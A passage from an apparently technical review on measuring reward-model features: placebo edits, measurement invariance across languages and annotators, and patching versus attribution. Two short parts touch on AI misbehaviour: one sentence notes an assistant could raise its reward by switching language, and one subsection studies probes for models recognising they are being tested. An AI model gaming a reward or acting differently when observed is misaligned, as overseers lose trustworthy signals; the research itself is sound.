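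*Preference Instability in Reward Models* interprets this as evidence that SAEs separate stable features from unstable ones. Another possible explanation is that the classifier learned to recognise GPT-4o's style, since it compared edited text with unedited text. When the researchers used Claude to write the paraphrases, the same classifier's accuracy fell to 72.5%, which suggests that style accounts for part of the result. A better comparison group would be GPT-4o paraphrases that did *not* reverse the preference.

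The order of the calculations may also matter. An SAE decides which units are active at each token before averaging, so a few unusual words can still affect the average. Averaging the raw states first can obscure the effect of those words. An SAE with a random encoder, like those in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, would have the same advantage, so comparing it with the trained SAE would show how much training contributed.

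The researchers then suppressed the 200 units whose activations had risen most after the edits. This is an intervention on the network, but here it serves as a check on what the edits revealed. On harmlessness pairs, it had these effects on the two Skywork models:

| Reward model and edit | Reversed pairs put right | Unedited pairs still correct | RewardBench 2, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
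| Llama, paraphrase | 29.5% | 85.8% | 87.0 → 81.4 |
| Llama, appended phrase | 25.2% | 83.9% | 87.0 → 81.3 |
| Qwen, paraphrase | 44.0% | 76.8% | 83.0 → 59.6 |
| Qwen, appended phrase | 60.5% | 74.8% | 83.0 → 57.9 |

Suppressing the units greatly reduced performance elsewhere, especially for the Qwen-based model, which lost more than 20 points on RewardBench 2. If the units had carried only superficial information, suppressing them should have done little damage. Some of the loss may come from the SAE's imperfect reconstruction, which replaces the original internal state during suppression.

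A control experiment on another reward model is more informative. Suppressing the selected units corrected 35.4% of the preference reversals caused by paraphrases, but suppressing 200 random units corrected almost as many, 34.8%. The edits stopped as soon as a preference reversed, so many of the edited pairs were probably near-ties that any disturbance could reverse again. For reversals caused by appended phrases, suppressing the selected units corrected 50.4%, compared with 27.0% for random units, so the selected units do seem related to those phrases.

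A trained correction, which uses all the SAE units to adjust the reward, worked better on appended phrases. It fixed 81.3% of the reversals on the Llama-based model and kept 96.1% of the unedited pairs correct, with hardly any loss on RewardBench 2. It fixed only 20.5% of the reversals caused by paraphrases. Unlike appended phrases, which have a recognisable vocabulary, paraphrases spread their changes over many ordinary words, so there may be no small set of "unstable features" to find.

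### No edit changes one thing only

All these experiments face the objection that an edit cannot change exactly one property of a text. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) use the language of causal inference to describe an edit as a compound treatment, which combines the intended change with the particular words that express it. An edit can change a patient's gender through a pronoun, a name or an explicit statement, and each version could affect a network differently, in which case "the effect of gender" has no single value. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) acknowledges the same difficulty for reward models, where improving one relevant quality of an answer may accidentally change irrelevant ones.

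Placebo edits are the most direct way to check whether a change in output comes from the edited concept or from editing the text at all. When Yang and colleagues changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time. The 14.9% figure alone would look like evidence of gender bias.

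A placebo has to be about as large as the edit it is compared with. In another experiment, increasing the share of altered tokens in a paraphrase from 5% to 60% raised the rate of changed answers on one medical question from 6% to 14%. Yang and colleagues therefore matched the size of the placebo to the size of the edit when they repeated an earlier study of gender and writing style, and only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. All five involved emotionally expressive wording and the smaller of two models. The method can detect strong effects, since swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers when the question was whether the patient was male.

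An edit that does no better than a placebo paraphrase may still have an effect, because some paraphrases also change the meaning and make the comparison too strict. Edits in opposite directions are more sensitive to a small systematic effect. Changing biographies from male to female and from female to male should move a gender-biased score in opposite directions, while the general disturbance from editing should not. Yang and colleagues tested this on biographies of professors and nurses, and found that a change to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in the larger of two Qwen3 models. The effect was clear but tiny, since the scores had a standard deviation of 15 to 20, and it changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did.

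Many of Klein's occupation probes were far more sensitive to gender than this. The studies are not directly comparable because they used different models and occupations, but the difference fits the finding that a probe can learn to depend on gender from its own training data.

Looking at the two directions separately can also reveal faulty edits. After training on balanced data, Klein's sentiment probes still moved slightly when an edit removed a negation. Replacing "not good" with "bad" removes a negation but also makes the opinion harsher, so the probes may have been responding correctly to a change in the concept.

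Double rewriting cancels out unintended changes that occur in both directions, such as corrected spelling, but not those that depend on the direction. In one of Reber and colleagues' sentiment examples, the first rewrite turned a list of what a criminal justice degree prepares people to do into a list of what it does *not* prepare them to do. ArmoRM's reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 after the second rewrite restored the positive version. The method attributes the 0.070 difference between the two rewrites to sentiment, but the reward model may have penalised a false or useless answer.

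Errors of this kind may be common. *RewardExplainer* (2026) had a language model add attributes to answers or remove them, and GPT-5-mini graded the rewrites from 1 to 10. Direct rewriting scored 9.38 for additions but 7.97 for removals. A more guided procedure raised the scores to 9.60 and 9.32. *RATE*'s assumption rules out lower quality in one direction, although a grade from a language model does not show which properties changed.

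People can catch some of these errors, and their labels can be used to check how reliable automatic filters are. Klein compared the two judge models with human labels on 529 of the restaurant pairs. Together the judges rejected 84% of the edits that failed to make the intended change, and 94% of the pairs they accepted were correct. But they also rejected half of the good edits, so the accepted ones may not be typical. For the near-best restaurant probes, sensitivity ranged from 0.26 to 0.89 on accepted edits and from 0.41 to 1.15 on all edits. The ranking of the probes hardly changed, so such edits seem safer for comparing probes than for reporting an exact sensitivity.

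*LIBERTy* (2026) generates its texts from an explicit causal model instead of rewriting existing ones. It argues that even human edits, like those in *CEBaB*, do not come from an intervention in the process that produced the original text. With a causal model, a researcher can change one variable and generate the text again, so the intended change and its consequences are known by construction. The drawbacks are that the results apply to generated texts and that a language model still has to turn the variables into words.

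Missing edits can also distort the results. *DynaCF* (2026) measures how much a reward model's preference changes when an edit neutralises formatting, verbosity or tone, and assigns a sensitivity of zero if no valid edit exists. Anyone using these scores as evidence of validity would have to exclude such cases, because otherwise answers that could not be tested would count as passing.

Some concepts may allow very few valid edits. Klein also tried to change which group a comment mentioned without changing how toxic it was, for example by replacing Muslims or gay people with Christians or straight people. The judges accepted only 13% of these swaps and 29% of swaps in the reverse direction, mostly because changing the group changes the claim. Edits meant to separate helpfulness from correctness would probably have the same problem, because incorrect answers are rarely helpful.

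## Comparisons across annotators, languages and contexts

A score of 2 on a helpfulness feature may not mean the same thing in Hindi, on a medical question or in next year's version of the reward model, even if tests with edited texts show that the feature ignores politeness in English answers about cooking. Human ratings may not be comparable either, because one annotator's 3 may be another's 4. Psychometricians study this problem as measurement invariance, which holds when a given level of the concept yields the same score in every group.

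### Intercepts and slopes

A simple model of a feature's score in group $g$ is

$$\text{score} = \tau_g + \lambda_g \times \text{concept} + \text{error}$$

The intercept $\tau_g$ is the expected score when the concept is at zero, and the slope $\lambda_g$ is how much the expected score rises per unit of the concept. The group $g$ can be a language, a subject, a type of prompt or, when the scores are ratings, a set of annotators.

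Configural invariance requires the same indicators to reflect the same concepts in every group, but lets intercepts and slopes differ. Metric invariance also requires equal slopes, and scalar invariance requires both equal slopes and equal intercepts. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) quotes William Meredith's stricter 1993 definition, which requires cases with the same level of the concept to have the same whole distribution of scores in every group, including the spread of the errors.

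Suppose a helpfulness head has a slope of 1 in both English and Hindi, but an intercept of 0 in English and 0.3 in Hindi. It will score a Hindi answer 0.3 higher than an equally helpful English one. A developer comparing average scores could then conclude that an assistant serves Hindi speakers better when it is equally helpful in both languages. If scores in each language follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a filter threshold that passes half of that assistant's English answers will pass 62% of its Hindi ones.

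Unequal slopes are harder to notice. If the Hindi slope is 0.5, Hindi scores are 0.3 higher at a helpfulness of 0, equal at 0.6 and 0.7 lower at 2. The averages could then differ in either direction, or not at all, depending on which answers the developer collected.

### The anchor problem

Some items in a questionnaire may work differently across groups while others do not. The review *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) defines differential item functioning (DIF) as a difference between groups in how people with the same level of the concept respond to an item. DIF is uniform if the difference is the same at every level, as with an unequal intercept, and non-uniform if it varies, as with an unequal slope. A difference in average responses does not establish DIF, because the groups may differ in the concept itself.

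Nobody observes the concept directly, so the data alone cannot separate these two explanations. Raising every group member's level of the concept by the same amount, and lowering that group's item intercepts to compensate, leaves all the predicted responses unchanged. Researchers usually separate the explanations with anchors, which are items they assume work the same way in all groups. Wallin and Huang illustrate the effect of a bad anchor with an example in which three of five items are fair and the other two give one group advantages of 0.6 and 0.8 on the log-odds scale.

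| Assumption | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Change in the group's estimated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items 1 to 3 are fair (true) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Item 5 is fair (false) | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.8 |

Both rows predict exactly the same responses. With the fifth item as the anchor, the three fair items look biased and the group seems to have more of the trait than it does. The difference between any two items is the same in both rows, so we can tell from the data that items 1 and 4 work differently relative to each other, but not which one is biased.

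When no item can be trusted to be fair, a researcher can choose the solution with the smallest total absolute bias. This sets the median bias to zero and recovers the first row, but it works only if most items are fair. If the true biases were 0, 0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, the method would take 0.6 as the baseline and report a bias of −0.6 in the two fair items. Similarly, if length inflated the scores of most reward heads in one language, the method would take the inflated heads as the baseline and flag the unaffected ones as biased.

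The choice matters in real surveys. *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems* (2026) tested a seven-item questionnaire about AI agents in online dating, which people answered in English or another language. Two items failed the invariance tests. When the model treated all seven items as invariant, average willingness to be on the receiving end of such agents seemed almost the same in both language groups. When the model let those two items vary between groups, the English group's average was 0.20 higher, a difference that the item biases had hidden. However, the study's main results hardly changed.

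In *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales*, Zheng (2026) examined a four-item scale used to infer authoritarianism from the qualities people value in children. Black Americans score higher on it than White Americans, although they tend to hold more egalitarian policy views. One possible reason is that valuing respect for elders reflects a family norm rather than a taste for hierarchy. When Zheng used only the items that passed tests of comparability as anchors and let the others vary between groups, the gap shrank but did not disappear, and authoritarianism predicted policy attitudes more strongly.

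### Is invariance a precondition?

Psychometricians disagree about how much invariance researchers must establish before comparing groups. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* calls invariance necessary for valid comparisons between populations. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) takes the same view of preference data, citing a 2000 review by Robert Vandenberg and Charles Lance.

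Christian Welzel, who created a widely used survey index of "emancipative values", argues that comparing countries does not require strict invariance. Bart Meuleman and colleagues have replied that ignoring violations of invariance distorts the conclusions. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models that uses Welzel's index, describes this exchange. It also cites an analysis by Boris Sokolov, according to which the index is not invariant across countries, except for its questions about reproductive choice. The psychometricians Alexander Robitzsch and Oliver Lüdtke have also argued that meaningful comparisons do not require invariance.

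Requiring exact equality seems excessive when a researcher can bound the error that unequal parameters cause. If average scores in two languages differ by 1.0, both slopes are 1, and the intercepts differ by at most 0.3, then the average level of the concept must differ by at least 0.7 in the same direction. With the same intercepts, an observed gap of 0.2 would be uninterpretable because the intercepts alone could produce it. How much invariance is needed therefore depends on the size of the observed difference and its intended use, and reward scores have several different uses.

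### Which uses of a reward need which level

Some of a reward's intercept belongs to the prompt and some to the answer. Let $\tau_p$ be the part that all answers to prompt $p$ share, $\tau_a$ the part that comes from the language or style of answer $a$, and $h_a$ its helpfulness. The gap between two answers to the same prompt is then

$$r_a - r_b = (\tau_a - \tau_b) + \lambda\,(h_a - h_b) + \text{error}$$

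Comparing two answers to the same prompt cancels the prompt's intercept. If the answers also have the same style, only the slope remains, so metric invariance (equal slopes) is enough to compare the strength of preferences across prompts or languages. In the Bradley–Terry model, a helpfulness gap of 2 gives a predicted preference of 88% with a slope of 1, but 73% with a slope of 0.5. Picking the better answer doesn't require equal slopes, because any positive slope gives the right order when there is no noise.

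| Use | What has to be equal |
|---|---|
| Picking the best of several answers to one prompt, all in the same language and style | Nothing, provided the slope is positive |
| Comparing the strength of preferences across prompts or languages | Slopes |
| Choosing between answers to one prompt that differ in language or style | Slopes, and the intercepts tied to the answer |
| Applying one threshold everywhere, or pooling scores across prompts | Slopes and all intercepts |

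An intercept tied to the answer is more dangerous in training because the assistant controls it. Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, subtracts the average reward of the sampled answers to a prompt, which removes any intercept they share. But if Hindi answers get an extra 0.3 in reward, an assistant can gain as much by switching to Hindi as by becoming 0.3 units more helpful. Experiments that edit an answer's formatting or flattery estimate this kind of intercept, with the answer's style as the group.

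### One reward scale in 23 languages

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores that four reward models gave to the same content in 23 languages. The prompts and answers came from RewardBench, a standard English-language test, and its translated version. Greek, Hebrew, Arabic and Hindi received some of the highest average scores and English the lowest. A language's average score had a rank correlation of −0.81 with its share of web pages, so languages less common on the web tended to get higher scores.

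With a single threshold at the median score, pass rates differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. On safety prompts, a Llama-based Skywork model passed 23% of English answers and 67% of Ukrainian ones. In one example, the rejected answer to a loaded question about free speech scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, although the model scored the better answer higher in both languages.

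A difference in intercepts alone shifts the scores of both answers equally, so it does not affect pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. Zhou and colleagues describe this bias as invisible to pairwise accuracy, but their own accuracy figures differ widely between languages. On chat prompts, the same Skywork model ranked 99% of English pairs correctly and only 74% of Hebrew ones, and another model ranked 97% and 56% correctly. The slopes or the amount of noise therefore probably differ between languages too.

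This complicates the main result, because the analyses of single scores used only the rejected answer from each pair. Suppose that rejected and chosen answers have a helpfulness of −1 and 1, and that the intercept is 0 in both languages. With a slope of 1 in English and 0.5 in Hebrew, the rejected answers score −1 in English and −0.5 in Hebrew. The model then appears to score Hebrew answers 0.5 higher, but the chosen answers score 0.5 lower in Hebrew than in English. A reward model that is worse at recognising bad Hebrew answers would therefore show some of the same pattern. Scoring the chosen answers in the same way would help separate the two explanations. The distinction hardly matters for a safety filter, since bad answers get through in either case.

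Giving each language its own threshold, which corrects the intercepts, reduced the gap in pass rates by 60.9% on average. A constant for each language cannot correct the differences in the spread of scores between languages, or particular items scoring differently in particular languages. The latter, which resembles DIF in questionnaire items, accounted for 18.8% of the variance left after centring the scores. Separate thresholds also require software that identifies the language correctly. When Hindi content was wrapped in English, a standard tool labelled 44% of the prompts as English, and the share of answers that passed rose from 50% to 75%.

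These results are for overall rewards and provide little evidence about named features. One of the four models has five attribute heads, and their scores differed more from each other in languages with higher average scores (rank correlation 0.73). Adding the same amount to all five scores would not change the differences between them, so the heads' intercepts or slopes probably vary by language in different ways. If so, a correction that makes the overall reward comparable across languages would not make its "helpfulness" or "safety" part comparable.

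All of this assumes that the translations are equivalent to the originals. Zhou and colleagues say that professional human translators produced them, but *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which also used the dataset, describes it as machine-translated. That paper introduces a benchmark with separate questions for ten cultures. The best conventional reward model picked the right answer out of four 78.1% of the time in German and 67.6% in Arabic. This gap doesn't establish a lack of invariance, because the Arabic questions may be harder and there are no common items to serve as anchors. The paper also reports that most reward models' scores depended more on surface features, such as explicit cultural labels, than on culturally relevant content, which would give answers with such labels a different intercept.

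### Probes that depend on the wording of a prompt

A direction in a network's internal state can vary with context too. Researchers have built directions for "evaluation awareness", a language model's recognition that someone is testing it. They average the model's internal states on prompts that announce a test, then subtract the average on prompts that resemble ordinary use. The method does not specify how to word either kind of prompt. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six versions of each and paired them in all 36 combinations around identical task texts.

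In ten small language models, two directions built with the same wording from different halves of the tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. When the wordings differed, the average similarity was 0.37. These directions were still far more alike than random ones, and about 27% of their variance was common to all the wordings. But testing stability only by changing the tasks would have greatly overstated how stable the directions were.

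The wording also changed whether evaluation awareness appeared to rise or fall with model size. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between size and apparent evaluation awareness was +0.94 with one pair of wordings and −0.82 with another pair that differed only in the ordinary-use half. Two published studies had reported opposite trends, and both fall within the range of results from Noël's design.

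Noël then split the variance of the scores by its sources. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of it, and most of the rest came from wordings that ranked the models differently. With one wording, the reliability of a comparison between models was 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, but unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. These estimates rest on four models, so they are very imprecise. In two other families, the reliability with one wording was as high as 0.263, still far below the conventional standard of 0.80.

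Nadaf computed directions in reward models by a similar subtraction, so a different set of contrasting answers might give quite different cosines with the reward head. Rebuilding each direction from several sets of answers and reporting all the cosines would show how much of the result is due to the concept rather than the choice of answers.

Noël rebuilt the direction for each wording, but a developer who deploys a probe keeps the direction fixed while the prompts change. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) also examined this case. It took probes that separate true statements from false ones when the prompt contains no instructions, then added an instruction to judge correctness. The probes performed much worse on several factual tasks, in some cases only at certain layers. Such a drop means that the slope fell or the noise grew, so metric invariance is doubtful even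 when the subject matter stays the same.

Transfer between networks has worked better. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) transferred probes from one language model to another by fitting maps between the models' internal states on neutral text, and the probes kept most of their performance. This is encouraging for reusing a feature in a new version of a reward model. However, a probe can separate the classes well in both networks but have a different intercept and slope in each, so its scores may not be comparable.

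### What annotators mean by "helpful"

Some of the lack of invariance in features comes from the ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that, for several reasons, an annotator's response may not express a stable preference. Someone with no opinion still has to give an answer, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. In the PRISM dataset of human feedback, one person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. People also construct preferences on the spot from whatever considerations are prominent at the time. One annotator gave 87 and later 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and a reader could find that reply either balanced or evasive.

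Checking whether annotators agree with themselves can detect both problems. In PRISM, the same person rated both exchanges in 683 nearly identical pairs, and 20% of those pairs received scores at least 15 points apart. The figure was 36% in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, but most of its prompt pairs differed in ways that should affect the rating. For the three pairs with equivalent meaning, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points. Inconsistent annotators also tended to rate prompts as less harmful, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment on 18.6% of prompts.

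Consistency checks cannot detect annotators who understand the question differently, because each may apply their own meaning with perfect consistency. "Helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Suppose Ana and Ben rate a precise but curt answer and a warm but vague one. Ana takes "helpful" to mean informative and gives them 4 and 1, while Ben takes it to mean supportive and gives them 1 and 4. Their ratings look like a conflict of values, but they might agree completely about which answer is more informative and which is more supportive.

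Averaging their ratings gives both answers 2.5, and a head trained on the averages would measure neither quality. Modelling Ana's and Ben's preferences separately would be sensible if they wanted different things from an assistant. If they only read the word differently, a personalised reward model would treat their readings as values and preserve the ambiguity. In that case, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repairing the measurement instrument, for example by rewriting the instructions. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) similarly distinguishes disagreement caused by unclear guidelines, which researchers should fix, from disagreement caused by personal beliefs, which they should record.

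Neither the inconsistency figures nor counts of disagreement measure how common such differences in meaning are, though the counts show how much disagreement there is to explain. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that annotators clearly disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. The HelpSteer2 figure includes annotations that the published version leaves out. In small hand-labelled samples of these disagreements from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, verbosity played a part in 38% and 44% of cases respectively, formatting in 20% and 32%, and an ambiguous task in 20% and 22%. Ordinary reward models predicted about equally strong preferences on pairs where annotators disagreed and pairs where they agreed.

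Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute most of these disagreements to individual taste, but an annotator who prefers the shorter answer may dislike long texts or may think that being helpful means saving the reader's time. A developer could tell which by asking Ana and Ben to rate informativeness and warmth separately, and then say which answer they would rather receive. If they agree on the ratings and the choice, they had interpreted the word "helpful" differently. If they agree on the ratings but choose differently, they want different things, and clearer instructions won't remove the disagreement.

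People may also agree on a concept but use the rating scale differently. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi et al., 2025) compared people's ratings of how harmful AI-generated images were, on a scale from 0 to 4, with the labels of trained raters, who followed guidelines to mark each image safe or unsafe. Among East Asian raters, images rated 3 were not reliably more likely to have been labelled unsafe than images rated 1, although the group as a whole distinguished severe cases from mild ones about as well as others did.

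The result depended on the standard of comparison. When Mishra and colleagues used the rest of the crowd as the reference instead of the trained raters, groups of Black raters diverged most. This is another instance of the anchor problem, because a group can look unresponsive to harm only relative to someone else's idea of harm. The raters judged single images and, in a second dataset, online comments, so the ratings do not show how large such differences are in the comparisons used to train reward models.

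Demographic groups may also be the wrong groups to compare, because people who read "helpful" as "supportive" need not share an age or a nationality. *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) describes a method that groups respondents by their answers and looks for unfair items at the same time. The method needs several items per concept and assumes that most of them work equally in all groups. It can't be used on a single overall helpfulness rating, which is another reason to collect separate ratings.

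### A full test for a reward feature

No published study seems to have tested a named reward feature for configural, metric and scalar invariance together. Developers are in a better position to do this than psychologists because they can translate an answer and score it again, while a psychologist cannot retest the same person with a different native language.

To test a helpfulness head in English and Hindi, a developer could start with a few hundred questions whose solution takes three steps, such as resetting a router. For each question, the developer would write answers with none, one, two or all three of the necessary steps, and use irrelevant sentences to keep the length constant. Every answer would then exist in both languages. With $H$ as the number of correct steps and $L$ equal to 0 for English and 1 for Hindi, the model is

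$$r = \tau_p + \lambda H + \delta L + \gamma H L + \text{error}$$

where $\tau_p$ is again the prompt's intercept. Configural invariance requires the head to rise with $H$ in both languages, and its relations with other heads, such as correctness and verbosity, to follow the same pattern. Metric invariance requires $\gamma = 0$, and scalar invariance requires $\delta = 0$ as well. Because the answers range from useless to complete, the test can separate a difference in slope from a difference in intercept, which rejected answers alone cannot do.

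Translation changes more than the language, so the test also needs a baseline. *Lost in Translation* (2026), which examines benchmarks of social bias, points out that earlier cross-language studies did not report how much scores differ under the same procedure when the language stays the same. The developer could translate the English answers into Hindi and back, then compare them with the originals. If the round trip alone shifts the scores by 0.2, a Hindi intercept of 0.3 is much weaker evidence of a language effect.

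The developer should also decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable for the intended use. Finding no significant difference in a small sample does not show that the intercepts are equal. If a shift of up to 0.1 in either direction is acceptable for a filter, the whole confidence interval for $\delta$ has to lie between −0.1 and 0.1.

This design assumes that an answer and its translation are equally helpful. That is reasonable for instructions on resetting a router, but not for an answer that recommends an American telephone helpline. Bilingual readers can catch such cases, but if they are asked to rate helpfulness in both languages, they may use the scale differently in each, which is the original problem. It is safer to ask them concrete questions, such as whether the third step is still present and correct.

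The same design works for comparing two versions of a reward model, with $L$ marking the version. Both versions can score the same texts, so no translation is necessary. But the units of the scores are arbitrary, so doubling every score makes no meaningful difference. The developer would have to use some answers, perhaps English ones about familiar subjects, to find the formula that converts old scores into new ones, and then test whether it also holds for medical questions, for Hindi and for answers in an unfamiliar style.

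## Experiments that change the network or its training data

The reward might not depend on a helpfulness feature even if that feature ignores padding, recurs in every training run and uses the same scale in English and Hindi. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recall in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that researchers in the late 2010s catalogued a great deal of information that probes could find in network states. They advise caution in drawing conclusions from its presence.

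To learn whether the reward depends on a feature, a researcher has to change the feature and see whether the reward changes. Editing the text can't isolate one feature, because any edit changes many at once. Activation patching and steering change the network's internal state directly. Attribution takes less computation but doesn't change anything, and its results are easy to mistake for those of patching or steering.

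### Attribution and activation patching

Each layer of a typical reward model has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and each part adds its output to the state that it received. The final state is therefore a sum, and so is the reward:

$$h = h_0 + \sum_k c_k, \qquad r = w \cdot h_0 + \sum_k w \cdot c_k + b$$

Here $h_0$ is the state before the first layer and $c_k$ is the output of component $k$. As before, this ignores the rescaling just before the head. The term $w \cdot c_k$ is the component's attribution. If a component contributes 3 to the preferred answer and 1 to the rejected one, it accounts for 2 points of the gap between their scores.

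In activation patching, the researcher runs the network on both answers and stores each component's output. The researcher then runs it on the preferred answer again, replacing one component's output with its output on the rejected answer and letting later layers run as usual. If the reward falls, the preferred answer's high score depended on that component. Patching from the preferred answer into the rejected one tests whether the component alone can raise the reward.

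The two methods can disagree completely. Suppose a small network has three components, and each answer has a property $e$, which is 2 for the preferred answer and 0 for the rejected one.

| Component | Output | Attributed part of the gap | Fall in reward when patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | $e$, at right angles to $w$ | 0 | 2 |
| Middle | $e$, along $w$ | 2 | 0 |
| Late | $e$ minus the middle component's output, along $w$ | 0 | 0 |

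The rewards are 2 and 0. Patching the middle component sets its output to 0, but the late component then produces 2 − 0 = 2, so the reward stays at 2. Patching the early component removes information that the other two use, and the reward falls to 0. Attribution gives the middle component all the credit because it measures only direct contributions to the final sum.

### Rankings that disagree on Skywork and ArmoRM

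The table breaks down by quality the average correlations reported earlier from Nadaf's comparison of the two methods, with one pair of answers for each quality. Each figure is the rank correlation between the size of a component's attribution and the size of its patching effect.

| Quality | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
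| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the feed-forward parts of the last three layers had the largest attributions, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points, but patching them barely changed the reward. Patching the feed-forward parts of the first two layers changed the reward by 30.31 and 11.53 points, although their attributions were unremarkable.

Nadaf explains the disagreement as redundancy. Parallel paths can make up for a missing late component, as in the small network above, while later layers can't restore what an early layer should have supplied. Redundancy probably accounts for much of the disagreement, but it can't explain the result for the last feed-forward part. No layer comes after that part to compensate for its loss, so patching it should have changed the reward by roughly the 5.60 points attributed to it.

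A more likely reason is that the two calculations use different tokens. Nadaf's attribution compares the last token of one answer with the last token of the other. The patch copies outputs position by position, up to the length of the shorter text. If the rejected answer was shorter, the preferred answer's last token kept its own values, so patching the last layer could not have affected the reward. If the rejected answer was longer, the preferred answer's last token received values from the middle of the rejected answer.

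The 30.31-point change is suspicious too. The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers in Skywork's helpfulness pairs was 6.4 points, so a patch that only made the preferred answer look like the rejected one should lower its score by about that much. The actual change was nearly five times as large, which suggests that mixing the outputs for two different texts put the network in a state unlike the one either answer produces.

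The small network is enough to justify the advice not to treat attribution as causal evidence, but the negative correlations may partly reflect how Nadaf built the patches. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) reviews earlier warnings that patching results depend on the choice of texts, the size of the patched component and how the outcome is measured. *Position* (2026), which asks researchers to state the assumptions behind causal claims, adds that a patch should not activate dormant parallel circuits.

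Nadaf also traced how the gap between two answers builds up by computing $w \cdot h$ after every layer. The gap reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the network on Skywork, and 64% to 78% of the way through on ArmoRM, depending on the quality measured. However, $w \cdot h$ can miss differences that the network has already computed. In the small network, it is the same for both answers after the early component, even though that component has already supplied everything the reward depends on. The late gap on Skywork therefore doesn't show that the reward is determined in the last few layers.

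### Predicting what a change will do

Patching is slow. Nadaf took about 30 minutes to test 64 components on one pair using a single processor. At that rate, testing a dictionary of 65,536 units would take three weeks per pair. Researchers therefore tend to shortlist features by how well their activations correlate with the behaviour being studied.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, proved that feature discovery scores generally can't determine the effect of changing a network's internal state. In one of their examples, the internal state has two entries that are equal for every text, and the network uses only the second. A probe on the first entry predicts the output perfectly, but changing that entry doesn't affect the output. More texts would not help, since the two entries never differ.

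The gradient of the output, meaning how fast the output changes as each entry of the state changes, does reveal the difference, because it is zero for the first entry. It also gives the right answer in the small network with three components. Raising the middle component's output by 1 lowers the late component's by 1, so the gradient for the middle component is 0, which predicts no effect. The gradient for the early component is 1, which predicts the full fall of 2. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all features.

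Guo and colleagues tested gradients on four language models with published SAEs. When switching off a single unit had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17% to 35% for a probe. The probe scored below 50% partly because it read only the last token, where many units were never active. It predicted no change for those units, which counted as a mistake. Gradients are reliable only for modest changes. When they steered by five times a unit's highest activation, the result differed from the prediction by more than half for most units.

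A unit may point in the right direction and still have no effect. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, built a toy network with known features and trained SAEs on it. For 2 of the 22 features in a well-trained SAE, and 17 in a poor one, the matching unit was never active when the feature was present. Some of these units had a cosine similarity of almost exactly 1 with the feature they matched.

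One cause is that a network can store two features as opposite directions, $+d$ and $-d$. An SAE unit's activation can't be negative, so a unit with direction $d$ is active for the first feature and inactive for the second. Switching the unit off therefore does nothing to a text with the second feature, but subtracting $d$ from the state produces that feature very specifically. If the first feature were "polite" and the second "rude", a monitor based on the unit's activation would never detect rudeness, even though a steering experiment would suggest that the unit controls it. In a small check on GPT-2, one of seven matched units had no effect.

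### Six concepts that all raise the reward

Nadaf's steering experiment added a multiple $\alpha$ of a concept's direction $v$ to the internal state, for six values of $\alpha$ between −2 and 2, and measured how fast the reward rose. The earlier cosines with $w$ came from the same six directions. On Skywork, the results were these:

| Concept | Cosine with $w$ | Rise in reward per unit of $\alpha$ | Rise divided by cosine |
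|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 |

Nadaf describes the slopes as causal and takes the straight-line responses as a strong sign that the network represents these concepts as directions. But the last column is nearly constant, and the reason is where the vector goes in. By default, the library adds it to the last token's state at the final layer, where only the rescaling and the head remain. If $v$ has length 1 and the rescaling divides the state by $s$, then

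$$r(h + \alpha v) - r(h) \approx \alpha\, \frac{\lVert w \rVert}{s}\, \cos(v, w)$$

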